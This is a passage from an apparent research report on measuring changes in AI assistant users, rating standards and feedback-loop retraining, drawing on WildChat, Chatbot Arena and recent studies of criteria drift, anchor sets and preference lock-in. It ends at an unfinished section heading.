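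### How far WildChat represents ordinary users

Much of the public research on how people use assistants relies on WildChat, including the studies by Kireyev, by Zhu and colleagues, and by Seegmiller and Preum. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, in exchange for sharing their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on a version with 4.8 million conversations and found a heavy skew towards proficient users. Even among the least active users, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations on WildChat and 5.1 percent on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6 percent on WildChat and 3.5 percent on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active group.

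About 39 percent of the dataset consists of prompts whose first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations, which suggests automated use. One template asking for image prompts accounts for 4.6 percent. Much of this activity came after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded the later period from their main analysis.

WildChat also identifies users only by a hashed IP address, so one person with a phone and a laptop may look like two light users, and an office may look like one heavy user. This makes any estimate of individual change less reliable, and some results differ from Copilot's. For example, WildChat's light and medium users tried a wider range of tasks over time, while Copilot's users narrowed theirs. Both datasets show that most habits are stable, and this shared finding is therefore more convincing than either dataset's estimate of how stable they are.

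Reweighting WildChat by topic would not make it representative. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from. Using only the users' messages, with giveaways such as privacy tags removed, the classifier was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

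They then matched pairs of datasets on what users were trying to do, the topic, how later messages related to earlier ones, and length. For WildChat and a collection from the Chatbot Arena site, accuracy at telling the two apart fell only from 79 to 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two logs can have the same proportions of coding, health and homework questions and still contain recognizably different requests. The test can't identify the cause, because the collections differ in dates, recruitment and incentives as well as users.

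These differences also affect tests that use simulated users. Suh and Chang trained one simulator on each dataset and used each simulator to test the same assistant on the same 100 math problems. The assistant's success rate ranged from 10 to 27 percent depending on the simulator's training data. If a company builds simulated users from last year's log, its tests of a new model will reflect last year's users, who may differ from its current ones.

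### Which traits to track, and how to build cohorts

Traits are useful for tracking the makeup of the user population if the current model cannot change them. At signup, a company can record the date, country, language, device, subscription plan and how the person arrived, such as through an advertisement or an employer. It can also record what the person asked for in the first few sessions. These early requests are informative because wording habits settle quickly, though the model running at the time will have influenced them. Current activity and satisfaction are poor traits for this purpose because a new release can move people between groups.

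A signup cohort usually contains everyone who joined in a given week or month, and people who later leave must stay on its list. Suppose half of a cohort succeeds with 60 percent of its requests and the other half with 80 percent. If the less successful half leaves, the average among active users rises from 70 to 80 percent, even though no user has improved. The company should report how many members remain active next to every average, and compare those members' recent conversations with their early ones.

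In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude users who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 with further controls, including country and model. The longer-standing users may have learned to use the assistant better. But they may also have been more technical from the start, or they may be the satisfied users who stayed, since the data exclude anyone who had joined and then left. In Copilot's records, heavy users differed from early on, which gives some reason to doubt that learning explains most of such gaps.

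A company can group users into cohorts by when they joined. Following one cohort from month to month shows whether its members are changing their behavior or leaving. Comparing the first month of each cohort shows whether newcomers differ from those who joined earlier. If a new release changes how people behave, older cohorts should shift at about the same date. If only the newcomers have changed, older cohorts will behave as before, while each new cohort will behave differently from the start.

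Analysts should also average over people, not only over requests. If the coders in a cohort become more active, coding will make up a larger share of the cohort's requests even if the proportion of each person's requests that involve coding stays the same. That matters for the training data, which consists of requests, but it isn't a change in anyone's interests. To account for this, Hicke and Tomlinson averaged within each person before averaging across people.

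Because categories miss so much, the company could adapt Suh and Chang's test by training a classifier to tell this quarter's requests from last quarter's. If the classifier does much better than chance on people present in both quarters, their requests have changed. If it succeeds only when newcomers are included, a change in the population is the more likely explanation. The test takes little computing, but someone needs to read examples afterwards because the accuracy alone doesn't show what changed.

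### Telling the model's effect from other causes

Even a clear change in who uses a model does not prove that the model caused the change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic saw personal use of the Claude app rise from 35 to 42 percent of conversations and coursework fall from 19 to 12 percent. Students in some countries were on winter break, and a surge of signups brought in more casual users. Some coding work also moved from the app to Claude Code, a separate product. Someone looking only at the app's logs would have seen programmers disappearing, although many were still customers.

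Weekends and deadlines can cause large changes in usage over even shorter periods. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June edition that personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing the same weekdays and the same season removes much of this variation, but a new product may not have a full year of earlier data.

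The effect of a price change is harder to separate from the effect of a new model, especially if both changes happen in the same month. The best clue is which users leave. Suppose a company raises its price and releases a version that gives shorter answers. Monthly departures rise from 8 to 9 percent among people who used to ask for short answers, and from 8 to 15 percent among those who used to ask for long ones. Both groups faced the higher price, so the 6-point difference between the increases estimates how much the new version raised departures in the second group. The estimate is good only if both groups care equally about price and the shorter answers did not persuade some of the first group to stay.

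Marketing mainly affects new signups. If a campaign ran in only some countries, the company can compare signups there with signups elsewhere. It can also check whether the change is confined to people who came through the advertisements. Wider adoption is more gradual and should affect many assistants at once. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, that this gap later narrowed greatly, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. A company that sees a similar shift should not attribute it to its latest model without further evidence.

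The model can influence arrivals too. If a version is unusually good at writing code, programmers will recommend it to other programmers, and the resulting signups will be easy to mistake for the general spread of AI through the profession. The cause of departures is also hard to identify when users can switch to a rival assistant, so competitors' release dates belong in the same record as the company's own releases and price changes. A randomized test that keeps some users on the old version can separate the new model's effect on departures from these other causes. It is less useful for explaining arrivals, because the company can only randomize people who are already users.

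## Checking whether users now rate by a different standard

A company's average rating can change because the answers changed, because different people are rating them, or because the same people, asking the same questions, have become harder or easier to please. Following cohorts helps to identify a change of raters. To detect a change of standard, the company has to ask people to rate the same answers again.

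### Why the same answer can earn a different rating

Someone who was delighted with an assistant's cover letter in 2023 might find the same letter bland today, after seeing better ones. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much expectations affect ratings. Each of 162 people worked with one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models after reading a page that described it accurately, or as a stronger or weaker model. Before trying it, those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work. Changes in people's impressions depended on whether the model had met their expectations and had no detectable link to how good the results were. The experiment lasted one session,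 and participants rated the model as a whole, not single answers.

People also get used to a style. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to a warm, relationship-seeking version and others to a cold, formal one. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Engagement ratings for the warm versions had fallen about as much as those for the cold versions had risen. Warmth made no detectable difference to helpfulness ratings or to how they changed over the month. A company that relied on first-week ratings would overestimate how engaging its users would find a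 warm assistant a month later.

Trust could also change how users rate answers. Cheng and colleagues found that one interaction with a sycophantic model raised people's trust in its ability by 6 to 8 percent and in its integrity by 6 to 9 percent. A trusting user may check answers less and rate them more generously, while someone who once caught the assistant inventing a source may mark down later answers that are fine. The experiments measured trust straight after the interaction, so they cannot show whether later ratings changed.

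### Criteria drift

Standards can change within a single sitting. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine programmers use a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. The programmers graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets, and grading changed their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

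If graders relax a rule because the current model often breaks it, their grades stop discouraging the fault, and retraining is less likely to remove it from the next model. Shankar and colleagues doubted that longer sessions would settle the criteria, because people were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such changes are genuine drift or only a response to the particular outputs. Answering it would require graders to grade the same outputs repeatedly over a longer period.

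### Stricter votes on unchanged models

The best long-term evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad." Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

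Chen and colleagues found that the same voters became more likely to reject both answers over time, by 1.90 points a month, so a change of voters doesn't explain the rise. New voters' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they joined. The standard must therefore have risen outside the site as well, unless later arrivals were naturally stricter. Harder prompts are not an obvious explanation either, since the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. But the log contains no text, so the prompts may have changed in ways its labels don't record.

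Chen and colleagues found no sign that people judge an answer against the last one they saw. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, which suggests that standards rise gradually, through experience.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models went from 19.4 percent to 20.6 percent, so the improvement would not have been visible from that figure alone.

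Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing AI models, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly. The log also can't show whether voters demanded more or had become better at spotting mistakes, or which other assistants they had used.

### Exposure to flattery and the loss of a familiar model

There is no direct evidence on whether using a flattering assistant changes how people later rate the same answers. The closest experiment is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, while their other ratings, such as how they felt afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly. Each rating was of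 a new conversation, so the trends could reflect changes in the conversations as well as in the standard people used to rate them.

In the same experiment, participants may have begun to judge their interactions with other people by a different standard. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. Perhaps other people had begun to seem less understanding than the AI. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

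Other experiments measure what people like, not how exposure affects their standards. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an objective assistant at 3.76 out of 5 and with the ordinary version at 4.41, but they rated each assistant right after using it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. Their choice of whom to talk to changed, but they may still judge the answers as before.

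The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how strongly people can judge a new model against a familiar one. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found that many users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, built their work around them, and felt that GPT-5 was a step backwards. About 27 percent of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the old model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers about 57,000 posts, also finds that people wrote a great deal about their own experiences with GPT-4o.

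These posts can't show that anyone's standard had changed, because the answers had changed too and the people posting were those who cared most. Users called the newer models "cold." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim across GPT generations and, as its title indicates, rejected it. A company can most safely conclude that ratings from the first weeks after a release partly measure users' unfamiliarity with the new model. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people needed time to like the colder versions.

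Researchers could settle whether flattery changes the standard users rate by if they randomly assigned people a flattering or a frank assistant for several weeks, then had everyone rate the same saved answers, and repeated the ratings a month later. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test with stronger and weaker models.

### Using an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of prompts and answers that people rate again at intervals. Suppose live approval of an assistant was 80 percent last year and is 80 percent now. The company saved a sample of last year's answers, which had 80 percent approval then but get only 70 percent when people rate them today.

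| Approval | Rated last year | Rated this year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's answers | 80% | 70% |
| This year's answers | not available | 80% |

By today's standard, the new answers are 10 points better than the old ones. The live figure stayed flat because a stricter standard canceled out the improvement. The company can't know exactly how last year's raters would have judged the new answers. Adding back the 10 points gives an estimate of 90 percent approval, but assuming that the stricter standard cut the odds of approval by the same proportion for all answers gives 87 percent. Reporting the 10-point gain by today's standard is safer because it requires no such assumption.

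The comparison is fair only if the people rating the anchors resemble the live users and the two sets of prompts are equally hard. Live ratings also include responses that a panel's ratings don't, such as polite thanks for failed work. A better design has one panel rate a mix of old and new answers to the same prompts, without being told which are which.

With enough returning raters, the company can also separate the effect of people changing their standards from the effect of having different raters. Suppose returning raters approved 80 percent of the old answers last year and 74 percent this year, while this year's whole panel approved 70 percent. Then 6 points of the 10-point fall come from the same people becoming stricter, and the other 4 come from differences between them and the new raters. Together, these two effects cancel the 10 points that better answers added.

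With 400 independent ratings on each date, the margin of error on the fall is about 6 points. A sample that size is enough to detect a 10-point fall, but detecting a 2-point fall takes about 3,500 ratings on each date. The ratings should cover many answers, because hundreds of ratings of the same five would mostly reflect those particular answers.

Chen and colleagues showed that this kind of correction can work on real votes. Of 18 fixed models with enough data, 17 appeared to be getting worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from comparisons that did not involve it and subtracted the result, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Saved answers would be an even stricter reference, because Arena's fixed models wrote new answers to new prompts.

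### Mixing ratings from different periods

A reward model trained on ratings from several years can treat a change in raters' standards as a difference in quality. Suppose last year's assistant wrote short answers and this year's writes long ones that are equally good. Last year's raters approved 80 percent of the short answers, and this year's stricter raters approve 70 percent of the long ones. A reward model trained on both sets will learn to score short answers higher, and the next assistant will write shorter answers even though they are no better.

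Giving the reward model the date of each rating doesn't solve this. If all the short answers come from last year and all the long ones from this year, the data can't show whether length or date caused the difference in approval. An anchor set can show this, because this year's raters also rate the short answers and approve 70 percent of them. If the company trains only on answers with at least 75 percent approval, the change in standard also means that it keeps last year's short answers and excludes this year's long ones, even though they are equally good.

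Pairwise comparisons remove a general change in strictness. A standard reward model predicts people's choices from the difference between the two answers' scores. If a rater becomes stricter by an amount *c*, the difference between answers A and B stays the same:

(score of A − *c*) − (score of B − *c*) = score of A − score of B

Among Arena votes that picked one answer over the other, the stronger model's share was flat in 2024, even as "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023, that share fell by as much as 9 points, though few people were voting then, and only on a small set of models.

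Comparing two answers cancels out a change in users' standard only if the change affects both answers equally. If users tire of warmth, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm answer loses more appeal than a plain one, and users may choose differently between them. Comparisons also can't show whether either answer is good enough, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking each time both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. If people only compare answers from the same release, the results can't show how one release compares with the next, so some comparisons need to include both old and new answers.

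People's choices also vary at random. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often on hard cases. For people with unstable answers, models trained on their earlier choices became worse over time at predicting their later ones. Some of these people had simplified their reasoning over time, while others seemed merely inconsistent. People can be even less consistent when comparing AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

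A company should not treat every reversed choice between two answers as a change in taste, because people are sometimes inconsistent. If inconsistency is the only cause and answers A and B are equally popular, about as many people will switch from A to B as from B to A. A lasting shift in one direction suggests that tastes have changed. Repeating a few pairs within the same session, as Keswani and colleagues did, shows how much inconsistency to expect when tastes have had little time to change.

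Old ratings can still be useful if the company compares only ratings from the same period. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who rated game-playing agents in real time. It compared only ratings given within the same five seconds and treated small differences as ties. When the feedback was good, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw ratings. For a chatbot, a week or a month would be a more natural window.

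Another approach is to give older data less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes theoretical and training results in which this limited the losses from changing preferences, while a standard method that weighted all comparisons equally got worse. Recent ratings reflect what users want now, but they also show more of the latest model's influence on users' tastes. If the company wants to prevent that influence from building up, favoring recent data may make the problem worse.

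### How anchor sets fail

Some saved answers become wrong. An answer about tax rates that was correct last year may deserve a lower rating today, and counting it would overstate how much users' standard has risen. The company should choose prompts whose answers will last, such as rewriting a paragraph or explaining photosynthesis, and recheck the facts before each round. Dated style is harder to handle. If users now dislike long bulleted lists, their standard really has changed, but only for that feature. Reporting results by type of answer will show whether approval fell for every type or only for lists.

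Raters may also recognize an answer and repeat their earlier verdict, which hides a change in their standard. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier ones. Mixing anchors with new answers and leaving months between rounds makes recognition less likely. When raters compare two answers, the company can also swap their order, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did to test whether raters were consistent. The company can also keep some anchors that each person sees only once. If new raters mark the old answers down but returning raters don't, the returning raters may be repeating verdicts they remember.

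The panel's standards can change even if nobody leaves. In the same month, Arena votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than votes from less experienced voters. A paid panel that rates answers every week may become stricter while ordinary users don't. Adding a new random sample of users to each round provides a check. If approval falls only among the long-standing panelists, their experience on the panel is probably the cause.

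An AI judge that never changes could replace the panel, but it would show only whether the answers improved by its own standard, not whether people's standards changed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often miss the fixes users asked for. The supplier may also update the judge without notice. To detect such changes, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had AI judges repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. Any systematic change in the gap between the judge's scores and those ratings had to come from the judge. This method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 test runs.

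Li also found that checking too often produces false alarms. A common statistical test, repeated after every new score, reported a change in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. A company should either set the dates of its checks in advance and adjust the test for the number of checks, or use a test designed for continuous monitoring, as Li did.

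## Following small errors and biases through repeated training rounds

A slight bias in users' ratings does little harm in one round of training, but it can change a model a great deal if it recurs in every round.

### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose an assistant writes half of its answers in a cheerful style, A, and half in a plain style, B. Users keep A answers 1.2 times as often as B answers, and the next model copies the mix they kept. That mix has 120 A answers for every 100 B answers, so A's share rises from 50 to 54.5 percent. Users then apply the same preference to the new mix, and the odds of A against B grow by the same factor again:

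odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × 1.2ᵗ

After ten rounds the odds are 6.2 to 1, so the assistant writes A about six times as often as B, and A's share is 86 percent. After twenty rounds its share is 97.5 percent. Users' taste has not changed, and if offered one answer of each kind, they would still favor A by only 1.2 to 1.

A weaker preference has the same effect more slowly. At a ratio of 1.02, the odds take 35 rounds to double, which is about a week at Cursor's fastest pace and more than three years at Meta's. A company would need roughly 40,000 comparisons to distinguish a preference this weak from no preference.

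An error compounds only if a preference reinforces it in every round. If a faulty batch of data raises style A's share to 60 percent once, and users keep both styles equally often, a model that copies what they keep will stay at 60 percent, so the loop gain is exactly 1.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) developed the theory with image generators in mind, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them. In the theory, a user picks one of several outputs, and the probability of picking each is proportional to e^reward, where the reward measures how much users like it. If there are many outputs to choose from, retraining on the picks multiplies every output's probability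 by e^reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The ratio of 1.2 above corresponds to a reward difference of 0.18.

When there are only two outputs to choose from, they often have the same style, so choosing between them doesn't change the mix. The same preference therefore multiplies the odds of style A by about 1.1 per round instead of 1.2, and A's share reaches about 71 percent after ten rounds.

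Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a model is repeatedly retrained on the outputs users pick, the average of e^reward rises every round until only the best-liked outputs remain. The size of each rise depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward, so the outputs become less varied as they improve. The proof assumes that users' tastes stay fixed, that each new model reproduces their picks perfectly, and that it trains on nothing else. Adding real data in every round can limit how far the model drifts.

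They also ran experiments on a generator of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. When the selection rule favored airplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. In a second experiment, the rule favored any image that a classifier could label with confidence. This rule didn't target a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix became steadily more uneven. An assistant's quality score could have the same effect if it is higher on some topics.

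In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces instead of assuming they stay fixed. They proved that, without outside data, a distinctive output can take over completely if the model and its users already lean far enough towards it. In their main experiment, when simulated users started out preferring airplanes, airplanes went from about 10 percent of images to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead if the users initially preferred them.

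The drift in taste probably contributed little to that result, because the users began with a strong preference, their taste moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output each round, and changing that rate left the pattern intact. Repeated selection was enough to produce the pattern. Selection can also be malicious, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that malicious selection could misdirect a model even when it trained partly on real images.

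### When a model's mistakes become labels

A model can also introduce bias itself, even when users have no preference. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose labels for new data enter the next training set, as can happen when a photo site tags pictures automatically. Suppose nothing in a set of hospital staff photos shows who is a doctor, and people have tagged two thirds of them "nurse" and one third "doctor." A model that always picks the most likely tag will label every new photo "nurse." If the model instead picks tags at random, in the proportions it learned, the share tagged "nurse" will stay at two thirds.

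In their setup, the dataset gains *m* examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the current model in each round. If training never shifts the bias by more than δ from the bias in the data, the total shift away from the original human labels never exceeds:

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

If people label one in five new examples, the multiplier is 5, so an error of 2 points can never grow beyond 10. This limit holds because people keep supplying labels that the model has not influenced. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the model doesn't change which inputs it receives. Both assumptions suit photo tagging better than a chatbot, whose users change their questions and their standards.

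In laboratory experiments, drift depended heavily on that first error. An image classifier trained on data in which half the images were dogs barely drifted. After 90 rounds in which models labeled 80 percent of the new examples, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 points, and its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points. A second model identified activities in photos and the people doing them. For activities where about 70 percent of the people in the data were women, its first version labeled the person female 90 percent of the time, and after 16 rounds that figure had risen to 97 percent.

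The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When it searched for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The first increase exceeded the formula's limit because nothing guaranteed that each round's error would stay below δ. With the search method, toxic output fell by about 3 points over the same rounds, so a team that tracked only toxicity would have seen an improvement even as the writing became more repetitive.

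### 127 runs of nightly training

Assistants are more complicated than either theory assumes, because someone or something has to interpret users' reactions before a model can learn from them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran such loops for up to a year with two small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. The 127 runs differed mainly in the judge.

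Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the average score on test tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Runs in which the model also read the user's reaction did no better, averaging 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14.

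The scores did not recover over time. In five more runs of that last kind, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Kongsilp also tried four ways of storing what the model learned, some meant to preserve earlier learning, and the scores declined with all four.

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model that read the user's request and reaction and was not trained during a run. In one experiment, the simulated users behaved more like people, and some gave up politely. Three of the five runs fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the judge had accepted one to three failed attempts that ended with the user thanking the model and leaving. The model bought nothing for one shopper, who wrote "thank you so much for trying," and the judge gave the attempt full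 marks.

The collapse was so quick because the model had barely learned to complete purchases. Before training, it did so in only 19 percent of test tasks, and almost all of the improvement under the true-outcome judge came from learning to finish. Training on an attempt that ends without a purchase teaches the model not to finish. Runs with a judge that could accept such attempts had at most six training examples on the first night, so a single bad example could make up most of the training. After that, the model rarely succeeded, and nearly everything the judge accepted was another failure.

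The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8 percent for the previous version. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the new version after the same simulated users had exposed the fault. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night.

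By day 60, however, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, about the level of self-judging, although at most 10 percent of their lessons were failures. The stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, against about 20 for the true-outcome judge. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier runs had even fewer and kept their gains throughout their two-week length. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause.

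Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help when users can't tell whether they got what they asked for. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the result is stored in a database the customer never sees. In 80 percent of the conversations the judge accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and called the result perfect, though the agent hadn't completed the task. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23 to 4 percent for the larger model and from 21 to 15 percent for the smaller one.

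Real users are often in the same position, for instance when they ask about a legal deadline. Nie and colleagues found that people give a thumbs-up while saying thanks and good night, which suggests that production ratings also contain some of this courtesy.

Even with perfect judging, training caused a problem on τ²-bench. About three quarters of the true successes came from airline tasks, which the models already handled best. After training on these successes, the larger model improved from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 percent on telecom tasks, which it was never trained on. Each condition had only three runs, and there were no runs without training for comparison. Still, the result suggests that training only on successes can narrow a model's abilities towards what it already does well.

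Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). This correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a run that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The runs with the true-outcome judge also strengthen the correlation, because they had no bad lessons and high scores. Without them it is −0.61, and among self-judged runs alone, the share of failures predicted little about the final score.

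The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one that never received a lesson ended at 6.

These were tiny models with simulated users, and most of them were learning one simple routine. The true-outcome runs also differed from the others in giving the model no second try at failed tasks. One thank-you mistaken for success would not ruin a model at a company that trains on thousands of examples a day. But if the company's reward model consistently scores thanks as success, collecting more data will not reduce the proportion of bad examples.

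### Mutual trust and locked-in beliefs

A feedback loop might also entrench people's beliefs. A model learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, which makes them more confident. The next model then learns from their confidence as if it were new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can lock a whole population into a false belief.

Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 users and one AI, each estimating the same number from repeated noisy measurements. Users combine their own evidence with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines its evidence with theirs. The weight λ₁ is how much the AI counts each user's confidence relative to its own, and λ₂ is how much each user counts the AI's confidence relative to their own. A weight of 1 means both count equally. Users don't account for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes what they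 told it.

Take 100 users, so that *N* is 101, and set both weights to 0.1. Suppose every user becomes one unit more confident. The AI counts a tenth of that from each of 100 people and becomes 10 units more confident. Each user then counts a tenth of the AI's increase, which is one unit. The users have received back exactly the confidence they put in, without any new evidence. This is the threshold in the theorem:

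(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

The left side is the loop gain for confidence, the amount that comes back for each unit put in. With weights of 0.09, the gain is 0.81, so the feedback dies away and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. With weights of 0.11, the gain is 1.21. Confidence then grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so later measurements hardly count and the group's estimates stay close to where the early measurements put them.

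Qiu and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the group has no chance of converging on exactly the right number. This result is weaker than "locked-in false belief" suggests, because the theorem sets no minimum error, so the group's estimate could still be close enough to be useful.

The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, weights of 0.001 would be enough, but only if the AI adds up their confidence as if each user were an independent source. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave all its users combined only as much weight as it gives itself, the gain would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

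Their simulation uses opinions instead of numbers. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano plays 100 agents and one authority, who discuss four debate topics from a Reddit forum. In each round, the authority reads everyone's opinions and gives its own, and then the agents update theirs. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The instructions made this outcome likely. The authority was told to choose one of the existing opinions, and the agents were told that the authority was an expert and that they had to take an unambiguous stance. No new facts were introduced that could have changed anyone's mind. The simulation shows that lock-in can happen under such rules, but gives little indication of how readily it would happen among real people.

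### Did WildChat's users lose variety?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in about 838,000 WildChat conversations collected over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion. They tested whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On the main measure, it turned downwards at all three.

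This method assumes that everything else changes smoothly around the switch. A new version can break that assumption by moving existing users from one model to another or by attracting different people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that different people drove most of the change on Copilot. But WildChat usually switched some time after OpenAI's public release, so a rush of curious newcomers on the switch date is less likely.

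Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out user turnover by following the most active 1 percent of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. After controlling for the user, the date and other factors, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and both rely on the same grouping of concepts into topics. The main measure fell just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07. This is some evidence of narrowing within individuals, but it comes from a few hundred heavy users of an unusual site, and people who stopped finding the models useful would have dropped out.

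In the same data, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. As people used the models more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people discover more uses for a model over time, and that light users who get little from it leave. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that other forces can outweigh any narrowing effect.

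Even if updates did narrow people's interests, this would not establish a feedback loop, because a new version that is better at certain tasks will draw users towards those tasks whether or not it has learned anything from earlier users. To test for a loop, researchers would need to compare an update trained on recent user data with a similar one trained without it. The WildChat results are consistent with the lock-in hypothesis, but also with turnover and an ordinary reaction to a new product.

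### Reading the curves

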